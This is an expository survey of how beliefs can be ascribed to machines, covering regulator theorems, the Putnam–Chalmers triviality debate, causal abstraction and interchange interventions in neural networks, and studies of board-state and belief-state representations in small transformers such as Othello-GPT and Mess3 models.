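An observer may interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if two conditions hold. Its beliefs must satisfy the consistency equation, using a model that includes the effects of its actions. Its readout r(x), which gives its action in state x, must also satisfy

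r(x) = π*(ψ(x)) for every state x.

The machine never receives the rewards. Like the hidden states, they need exist only in the interpretation.

The counting machine bets on heads when d is positive, bets on tails when d is negative and passes when d is 0. Suppose that each bet wins or loses a pound and costs a fee of 5 pence, and that the coin's chance of heads is 2/3 or 1/3. When d is 1, the machine's probability for heads is 5/9, so a bet on heads gains about 6 pence on average after the fee. When d is 0, any bet loses 5 pence on average, so passing is best. The machine therefore acts optimally in every state.

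With a fee of 20 pence, the bet at d = 1 would no longer be worth making. But if the chances were 3/4 and 1/4, the bet would gain 25 pence on average before the fee, and the machine would again be acting optimally. So an observer who knows the goal can use the machine's actions to rule out some beliefs, while one who doesn't can adjust the fee to suit the beliefs.

Much stranger combinations of beliefs and desires also meet both conditions. For example, the hidden state could be a copy of d, with heads having a chance of 1/3 when d is positive, 2/3 when d is negative and 1/2 when d is 0. The machine then believes that tails are due after a run of heads. If its reward is also a pound for every bet it loses and minus a pound for every bet it wins, it should bet on heads when d is positive, which is what it does. On this interpretation, the machine commits the gambler's fallacy and wants to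 lose, but it is still perfectly rational because its beliefs update consistently and its actions are optimal.

The definition is stricter about mistakes because it requires exact updating and the best action in every state. An agent that only does well most of the time doesn't solve the POMDP at all. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one example of what an agent could be, not as a realistic account of living things.

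### The internal model principle

An older idea holds that anything that successfully controls its surroundings must contain a model of them. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but their theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Control theorists later proved stricter results, known as the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects one version of this principle to interpretation maps.

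In this version, an environment disturbs a system called the plant, and a controller tries to keep the plant in a target state. Suppose the environment is a tide that repeats exactly every twelve hours, the plant is a harbour and the controller operates a gate that keeps the water level. The principle makes three assumptions about them:

- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
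- Once it is there, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, not on its input.
- From then on, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The gate meets these assumptions if its controller sets itself by the water level and then runs as a twelve-hour clock. If the state of the environment is the hour of the day, the clock is a coarse-graining of the environment that passes the translate-and-update test. The internal model principle calls such a coarse-graining a "model". Without the third assumption, the controller is still a model of the whole settled system.

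Baltieri and colleagues proved that reversing such a map always gives a consistent interpretation, in which beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. When the clock reads 3, the controller believes that it is either 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. An hour later it believes that it is either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. The world model in this interpretation is less precise than the world, because it allows either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. to follow 3 a.m. The controller can't tell morning from afternoon.

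These beliefs are very limited. They never respond to an input, and no two controller states have a possibility in common. The second assumption is also strong. A controller that has to correct for noise while holding the water within a margin keeps using its input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### A regulator theorem for embodied agents

In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a version that drops these assumptions. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of machine state and environment state that count as success. The machine is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty set of combinations that the system never leaves once it is there.

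Suppose a room warms by one degree at each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the temperature. It switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below, switches it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

| Thermostat | Temperature | Next temperature | Thermostat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
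| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

If success means keeping the room between 18 and 22 degrees, these four combinations form a regulating set. The observer takes the machine in state x to believe that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in that set. So the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

These beliefs update consistently as long as the machine is allowed to forget information. If the thermostat is on, it can infer that the room will next be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 20, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, so it believes only that the room is at 19 or 20, which is less precise but still true.

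By the theorem, a collection of combinations is a regulating set exactly when the resulting beliefs meet three conditions: they update consistently, at least one state has a belief that some environment state satisfies, and in every state the machine believes that its goal is being met. If regulation succeeds, an observer can therefore ascribe to the machine beliefs about the real environment that stay true as long as the system remains in the regulating set. These beliefs need not include probabilities, and other beliefs may also fit.

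The thermostat also has other regulating sets. The largest includes every combination from which the room stays within range. An observer who chooses this set will say that the thermostat believes the room is between 18 and 21 degrees when it is on, and between 19 and 22 when it is off.

The beliefs also do not have to change, as a detective's would with each clue. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief is always that the door is in one of the positions in the regulating set. That belief remains true because the doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and use it to explain robots that perform tasks without any apparent model. According to the theorem, such a robot has a model, but it may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

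The observer chooses where the machine ends and its environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use. The system doesn't determine these choices, but once they are made, its dynamics determine whether the interpretation is consistent. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two claims that people make with the good-regulator idea and treats them as alternatives. The first is that a predictive model can usefully describe an organism's behaviour. The second, which needs empirical evidence, is that the organism's internal organisation contains such a model. The theorem about embodied agents supports only the first claim.

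### What good performance requires of memory

Other results show that some tasks do require a machine to have different internal states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a robot returns to a door it can't yet see. The door is open with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, although the robot's latest sensor reading is the same in both. A robot whose memory is in the same state after both histories must bet the same way each time. If the histories are equally common, it wins half its bets on average, whereas the best possible robot wins 90 per cent, so it falls about 44 per cent short of what is achievable.

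In general, suppose the probability of the event is at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. If the agent's memory merges the two histories, the agent loses at least a fraction 2γ / (1 + 2γ) of the best possible success rate, on average over such pairs and bets. An agent that loses less than this must distinguish the histories in its memory. The result also holds for agents that randomize their choices or aren't optimal. It excludes the doorstop, because no fixed bet can do well after both histories.

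The memory only has to distinguish histories that call for different bets. If the door were open with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.7 after the other, the robot should bet on "open" both times, so it could safely store both histories as the same memory state. The theorem also shows only that two internal states must differ, not what each one represents.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures success by how much a regulator simplifies what happens in the world. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the world's output. Let M be the number of bits that we save in describing the world if we already know the regulator's program. If we give shorter programs a higher starting probability, then the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most

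C × 2^(M − Δ), where C is a constant.

A pair with a large Δ and little shared information (M) is therefore improbable by this measure, yet people build such pairs all the time. A simple thermostat can keep a room steady through years of changeable weather, which makes Δ large, but M stays small because it can't be much greater than the length of the regulator's program. Sharing information with the world is also a weaker property than having beliefs, since M doesn't connect any particular state of the regulator with a proposition.

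### Choosing among interpretations

Virgo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, might favour one interpretation. If an engineer built the counting machine for coins with chances of 3/4 and 1/4, then d = 2 means 0.9. If another built an identical machine for coins with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, the same state means 0.8. The machine's state and history would then together determine its beliefs. On this view, an identical machine that came together by accident has no particular belief about coins, however well it bets. Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent ignores history, but Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed one in 2022 that takes account of how a system came about.

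We could also use the environment to choose between interpretations. Suppose the machine works in a casino where half the coins have a 2/3 chance of heads and the other half have a 1/3 chance. When d is 2, the coin favours heads 80 per cent of the time, so a belief of 0.8 is accurate and 0.9 is overconfident. But if we always choose the interpretation that fits the present environment, we lose the possibility of error that the consistency equation allowed. We could instead choose the interpretation that fits the environment where the machine was built or trained, and keep it when the machine goes elsewhere. A machine from this casino would then be overconfident in a casino that uses fair coins. This approach suits trained networks whose data come from a known source.

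Simplicity is less helpful. It counts against the interpretation that the machine thinks tails are due and wants to lose, because that needs a more complicated model of the coin. But it gives little reason to prefer chances of 2/3 and 1/3 to chances of 3/4 and 1/4, since the two models differ only in one number. It also favors the trivial interpretation, which is the simplest of all. An observer therefore has to balance simplicity against how much the beliefs explain, and McCarthy's criteria didn't settle how to do that either.

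Virgo and colleagues mention a biological way to define a system's goal, by counting as good every state in which the system still exists. This might suit a bacterium, but it would give a thermostat no goal concerning the room, because a thermostat survives at any ordinary temperature. They also suggest studying every possible boundary, goal and regulating set, or scoring the choices numerically, but they don't propose a particular score.

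More varied behaviour could separate 0.8 from 0.9. Nayebi proved that bets at even odds can't always do this, because two environments can give an event different probabilities and still make the same bets best in every case. It helps to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat the offer with different lotteries. At d = 2, the counting machine expects heads with probability 0.6 if the chances are 2/3 and 1/3, and 0.7 if they are 3/4 and 1/4. If it is offered ten lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, it should prefer the coin six times in the first case and seven times in the second.

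We can estimate an event's probability as the share of K evenly spaced lotteries to which the agent prefers the event. The average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the average fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For an ideal agent and ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. As in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this method estimates the true probability, and recovering a false belief would require a further assumption about how the agent chooses.

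The counting machine cannot respond to a lottery. It has three actions, and at d = 2 it bets on heads whether that state means a probability of 0.8 or 0.9.

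## 2021 to 2026: Testing a higher-level description by intervening below it

An observer with access to the counting machine's register can test it without lotteries, by changing d from 0 to 2 and seeing whether the machine then bets as it would after two heads. Since 2021, researchers have used changes like this to test whether a trained network has the internal variables that a higher-level description ascribes to it. An older philosophical argument shows why matching states with descriptions isn't enough.

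### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a rock can be said to implement an automaton that alternates between states A and B from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice, and its states in the seven minutes can be labelled s₁ to s₇. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the automaton's sequence, ABABABA. If having a belief consisted of implementing the right automaton, a rock would therefore have every belief. John Searle similarly argued that his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

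Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched only one run. If an automaton moves from state A to state B, an object that implements it must be disposed to move from a state corresponding to A to one corresponding to B, however it got there. This must also hold for states that the automaton doesn't enter in that run. If the weather had been different at 12:02, the rock might not have been in a state corresponding to B a minute later.

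Chalmers then found that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which goes through its states reliably, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For any automaton without inputs, we can match the clock's states to one run of the automaton when the dial is at 1, to another run when it is at 2, and so on. The object therefore implements every such automaton. For automata with inputs, a record of all the inputs so far can replace the clock. If we add such a record and a dial to a machine that always outputs 0, the machine also implements an automaton that tests whether each input is prime and outputs 0 either way.

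Chalmers's solution was to require states with several components, each in its own physical region. The object must respond correctly to every combination of component values, including combinations that mix values from different runs. A few imaginary objects still meet this requirement, because each of their components records the previous state of all the others. With three components, these records triple in size at every step and would soon outgrow the known universe. He thought a better definition should exclude these objects too, but he left that to others.

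Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. Chalmers had already granted that a rock can match a trace, so he and Bishop disagree about whether unrealised possibilities matter to having a mind. A trace is not enough to determine what a machine would do if its state were different.

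### Causal abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, asked when a model of someone's beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of their neurons. They represent each level as a causal model, a set of variables with an equation that gives each variable's value from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. If τ translates low-level states into high-level ones and ω translates interventions, the main requirement is

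τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), ω(i)) for every input x and every allowed intervention i,

where L and H give the states that the two models reach. The translate-and-update requirement had the same form, but it covered only the machine's own changes. This one also covers changes that someone makes from outside.

An earlier definition let the observer choose ω freely, so two models with different causal structures could count as abstractions of each other. For example, a switch controls a lamp in one model, and the switch and lamp are independent in another. If we may set only the switch in the first model, and may only set both to the same position in the second, the lamp always matches the switch in both models. Beckers and Halpern prevent this by letting τ determine ω. Suppose the low-level model contains 99 voters and the high-level model contains only the totals for three groups of 33. Fixing all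 the votes in a group fixes its total, so this corresponds to an intervention on the total, but fixing one vote leaves the total open and corresponds to no high-level intervention.

In constructive abstraction, the version researchers apply to neural networks, the observer also gives an alignment. This assigns each high-level variable its own set of low-level components, with no overlaps, and a rule for translating their values into the variable's value, though some components may be left over. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without an alignment, the two models could agree under every intervention and we still wouldn't know where the network represents a given variable. McCarthy's approximate theories also had parts we could change separately, but he gave no test for whether the underlying machine had matching parts.

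### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this definition into an experiment. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores the result in a certain component, and then adds z.

To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3), where it outputs 6. We also run it on (4, 0, 1) and save the component's activations. In an interchange intervention, we then rerun the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the component's activations with the saved ones, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If the component stores S, the network should now add 4 and 3 and output 7. Most other hypotheses predict a different output.

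| What the component stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 |
| y + z | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| x + y + z | 5 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

A component that stored z would also give 4, so one swap can't rule out every other hypothesis. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them, and the hypothesis has to predict the correct output for every pair. Real networks rarely match a hypothesis this closely, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

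Swapping is easier than setting the component to a chosen value because we don't need to know how the network encodes the number 4. We copy the component's activations from a run in which S was 4.

### Stored but unused

Suppose the network also copied S into a component with no connection to the output. A probe, a simple model trained to predict a quantity from activations, could predict S perfectly from that component, but swapping the component's contents would leave the output at 6. The component would be like the light on the robot's back, which comes on before the robot opens a door but doesn't cause the door to open.

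Geiger and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in a network based on the language model BERT. The network judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right about 88 per cent of the time on sentences with complicated combinations of "every", "some" and "not". One hypothesis was that the network works out how the objects of the two sentences are related, for example that every odd idea is an idea, and uses this relation to reach its answer. The researchers tried all million swaps between 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had judged correctly, at each of many locations. Probes found the relation at nearly every location, but the swaps showed that the network used it at only a few.

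Even at the best location, in the network's fourth layer, some swaps didn't give the predicted result. Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave that result, and claimed only that the network used the relation on that set.

### Testing a belief

We can test a belief in the same way. Suppose a robot is waiting in front of a closed door, and we think a certain component stores its belief about whether the door is open. We save that component's activations from a run with an open door and insert them while the robot waits. If the robot wants to reach the corridor, it should drive at the closed door. If it wants to stay in the room and recharge, the swap shouldn't make it drive anywhere. If the swap makes it drive regardless of its goal, the component stores something more like a command than a belief.

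An inserted belief should also update correctly on new evidence. If the counting machine is at d = 0 and a tail arrives, it bets on tails. If we first insert d = 2 from another run, the same tail lowers d to 1, so the machine should bet on heads. This test would distinguish a machine that accumulates evidence from one that merely displays a running total. It would also distinguish the two robots that bet on the stiff door, because only one of them stores the probability. But swaps can't show whether d = 2 means a belief of 0.8 or 0.9, since every swap would have the same result under either interpretation.

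Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions for a component to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the component can be wrong. An inserted belief that a closed door is open meets the third condition, but mistakes that arise without intervention are harder to identify. Suppose the adding network is always right except that it treats 7 + 8 as 14. An algorithm that adds correctly except for giving 14 for 7 + 8 fits the network perfectly, and judged against that algorithm, the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the sum, we have to prefer ordinary addition, a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

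*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies causal abstraction to goals. In an actor-critic system, which learns from reward, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward they will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction and the critic minimises its own error, so neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the whole system nevertheless pursues the reward, because a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of it. They count something as an agent if it always makes the best response for some utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Anything meets this condition if every outcome has the same value, as with the "doom" environment. To exclude such cases, they also require an agent's policy to change in response to at least one change in the mechanisms around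 it.

### Variables spread over many neurons

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that representations in trained networks often overlap, so we can't always assume, as we have so far, that a variable has neurons of its own. Suppose two neurons in the adding network have the activations n₁ = S + 2z and n₂ = 2S − z, and the output is (3n₁ + n₂)/5, which equals S + z. Neither neuron stores S by itself, but the combination (n₁ + 2n₂)/5 equals S.

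| Run | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3), so S = 3 and z = 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| (4, 0, 1), so S = 4 and z = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| (1, 2, 3) with n₁ swapped | 6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| (1, 2, 3) with n₂ swapped | 9 | 7 | 6.8 |
| (1, 2, 3) with only the S part swapped | 10 | 5 | 7 |

If we plot n₁ against n₂, S and z vary along perpendicular directions. Rotating the axes to line up with these directions therefore gives two new variables that we can swap separately. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a method called distributed alignment search, which learns such a rotation by adjusting the axes until swaps along them give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

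One of its test cases was a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the researchers found no sets of neurons that played the roles of the two within-pair comparisons, but the algorithm fitted the network after a rotation.

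### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a simple kind of alignment, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires alignments to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the observer may relabel the activations in each layer in any way at all, as long as the relabelling is reversible. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets these conditions:

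- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If we ignore rounding, the second condition almost always holds in untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues think it usually holds in practice.

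An adding network that never computes x + y shows roughly how this works. A layer's activations still distinguish all 1,000 inputs, so we can relabel each activation pattern as a value of S = x + y together with a note of which input produced it. We then set S to 4 but leave the note at (1, 2, 3). No actual run produces this combination, so we can translate it back into any unused activations, and we choose ones that make the rest of the network output 7. The hypothesis that the network computes x + y passes the test, although the sum came from our relabelling.

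Geiger, Harding and Icard see this as a stronger version of the triviality argument. The layer that distinguishes every input plays the same role as the record of inputs in Chalmers's example. Chalmers blocked that example by requiring separate physical regions for separate components, but an arbitrary relabelling removes this requirement.

The theorem shows only that a suitable alignment exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. On the task with four objects, rotations worked much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible non-linear alignments were almost perfect in every layer. With the most flexible alignments, even networks with random weights scored over 80 per cent.

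A second task used sentences such as "Ann and Ben met at the bar, and Ben gave a mango to", where the next word should be "Ann". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on language models from the Pythia family. It perfectly fitted models with random weights, although these couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. By contrast, an algorithm for the four-object task that copies the first object never scored much above chance with any alignment the researchers trained, probably because those alignments weren't flexible enough.

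### Which alignments to allow

The theorem no longer applies when alignments are restricted to rotations and other linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear alignments became accurate only as the model learned the task, as they should if the method detects something in the model. But linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may add something that is not in the model. They can also miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear way. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in a sequence. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large language model.

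Another remedy is to test the alignment on new inputs, though the result depends on how they differ from the old ones. The random Pythia models had passed on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested alignments on names that hadn't occurred in training.

A third option is to prefer simple alignments and accept some loss of accuracy. An alignment with eight layers fitted the largest model at every stage of training, while alignments with one or two layers fitted it only at later stages. The complexity needed seems to reflect how much of the computation is done by the model rather than by the alignment. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and they note that researchers had the same argument about probes without settling it. They conclude that the choice must depend on the case.

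Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived alignment, because we can use the alignment to control the network. But the alignment may not give us a good explanation. They want explanations that predict what a system will do in untested situations, and a contrived alignment is unlikely to help with that. In one study they cite, linear alignments helped predict whether a language model would answer correctly when the same question about prices used Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

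This reply makes the quality of an explanation depend partly on what we want to predict, much as McCarthy's useful ascriptions did. It still improves on his position, because whether a given alignment works on new inputs is a fact about the network. But it doesn't tell us in advance which alignments to try, and researchers have mostly kept using linear ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses linear alignments to study how a Llama model does arithmetic with concepts that repeat in a cycle. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes linearity part of the definition of a representation and limits how far the maps can stretch a vector.

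For the robot at the door, we would test the alignment on new inputs by finding it with office doors and then trying it on a lift. If inserting "open" makes the robot drive at closed lift doors too, the component represents whether a door is open. It represents something narrower, such as whether an office door is open, if the swap works only in the office.

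## 2022 to 2026: Small networks whose correct beliefs are known

Researchers can test whether an inserted belief has the right effects only if they know what those effects should be. That was easy for a robot at a door, but nobody can calculate what an ideal reader should believe after each word of a newspaper article. Researchers have therefore designed processes that generate artificial data and trained small networks on the data alone. Because they know the process, they can calculate what an ideal observer would believe at every step and compare this with the network's activations.

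### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, called Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The network learned to predict legal next moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, and Othello has too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

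Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this well, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may itself be computing the board state. Linear probes, which are too simple to compute much themselves, got fewer than 80 per cent of squares right.

Linear probes had failed when they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes worked. With these labels, the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. To recover a disc's colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear map can't do.

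*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these results with guessing the board from where the players had placed their discs, ignoring any later flips. The linear probe for black and white was right about 74 per cent of the time, worse than this guess. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right about 99 per cent of the time and recovered 92 per cent of what the flips add.

Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that a disc appeared to belong to the other player, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda's group got the same effect by changing the activations along their linear directions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the edits worked best when made in several layers, probably because many layers help to build the representation of the board as well as use it. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in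 networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions found with one version changed predictions in another almost as well as directions found with that other version.

These experiments give good evidence that the network stores a board and uses it. But the moves determine the board completely, so an ideal observer is always certain of the board's state. Othello therefore can't show whether a network represents uncertainty correctly.

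### Belief states in a triangle

A hidden Markov model produces a sequence of tokens while moving between hidden states. Its current state determines the probability of each pair of next token and next state. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three positions in this cycle. An observer who arrives partway through first gives each state a probability of 1/3.

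| Tokens seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first token is certain to be 0 if the process was about to emit 0, and has probability 1/2 of being 0 if the process was about to emit a random bit. After a 0, the first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, so its probability is 2/3. In that case the process is now about to emit 1, which gives the 2/3 in the second row. Bayesian filtering gives the remaining rows in the same way.

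Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. More states require a shape with more dimensions, and all these shapes, including the triangle, are called simplices.

The last two rows of the table give the same prediction for the next token, but they are different points in the triangle and lead to different predictions for the token after it. If the next token is 0, an observer who had seen "0, 1" knows that another 0 will follow, while one who had seen "1, 0" knows that a 1 will.

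### Finding the triangle in a network

The main experiment by Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85. The correct beliefs after all possible sequences, plotted in the triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

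They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter. At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. This network's residual stream had 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to find the best linear map from these numbers to the three correct probabilities, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal.

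A flexible enough map might produce a fractal from any data, so they ran several controls. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the sequences also worked on the rest. A map fitted to activations paired with the wrong beliefs sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The pattern became sharper during training.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The geometry of these states was present in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer. Distances between the points read from the network accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between correct beliefs, but only 31 per cent of the variation in distances between next-token predictions. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only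 for predicting later tokens.

The regression gives an interpretation map, and the beliefs it assigns change almost as the consistency equation requires. The regression doesn't explain how the network produces these beliefs, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. Good prediction also doesn't require such a map. They cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

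### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the previous belief and the latest token. A single transformer layer can't work through a sequence one token at a time like this, because its attention mechanism, which carries information between positions, processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up a contribution from each.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the best sum of this kind would be and compared it with one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. If π is the belief before any tokens, the constrained belief is

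π + Σₛ [P(present state | token s) − π].

Each token contributes a correction to π, calculated as if it were the only token seen. In Mess3, a correction from n steps ago is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The trained networks' attention weights decreased at this rate, and the vectors the networks added for A, B and C pointed towards the corners of a triangle.

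We can see how this differs from Bayes' rule by calculating both after a run of As, for a process where x is 0.15 and each state emits its own letter 60 per cent of the time.

| Number of As | Probability of state A by Bayes' rule | Constrained sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Under Bayes' rule, another A has less effect when state A is already likely, but in the sum it has the same effect whatever the other letters were. The next part of the transformer, which processes each position separately, converts these sums into values close to the exact beliefs. Someone who looked only at the network's output would conclude that it follows Bayes' rule, although the intermediate values are not the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives at any stage.

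The formula matches the networks best when each state emits its own letter between 20 and 60 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent, the figure in the 2024 experiment, the formula would give state A an impossible probability of 1.29 after two As in a row if x were 0.05. The theory also predicts the wrong direction for some vectors at the first two positions, an error Piotrowski and colleagues couldn't explain.

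It made the surprising and correct prediction that networks need a second attention head, meaning a second set of attention weights, when x is more than 1/3. The process then tends to leave its state, so evidence for state A now is evidence against state A one step later. The corrections should therefore alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head predicted worse and reproduced the geometry incompletely. Networks with two heads succeeded by using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. Bayes' rule has the same form for every x, so we can't explain the need for a second head without looking at the lower level.

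Other networks depart from exact updating in different ways. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on another three-state process and found that its weights nearly matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens, although an exact belief can depend on much earlier tokens. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained a Mess3 network for 100 times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in reading its beliefs fell at first, then rose slightly and began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't represent the beliefs exactly, so this network may have been settling on a close approximation that it could represent. Farrugia-Roberts ran only one network for that long.

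### Tasks with exact answers

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested transformers on "Bayesian wind tunnels". In these tasks, a formula gives the correct belief and every sequence poses a new problem, so a network can't succeed by memorising answers.

In one task, a secret code replaces each of 20 symbols with a different one. After seeing 12 pairs, an ideal observer has eight equally likely replacements left for the next symbol. This is three bits of uncertainty, as much as in three coin tosses. Averaged over all positions, the transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits.

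In another task, each sequence begins by specifying a new hidden Markov model with five states. On sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 steps it was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times as large. Exact Bayesian updating would be equally accurate at any length. The network's error grew gradually, with no jump after step 20, which Agarwal and colleagues take as strong evidence that it learned a recursive algorithm. But an approximation that slowly loses accuracy would produce a similar increase.

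They also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error rose from 0.0016 bits after 20 steps to 1.79 bits after 50. Both networks follow Bayes' rule closely on the sequences they were trained on, and the difference between their mechanisms shows only on longer sequences.

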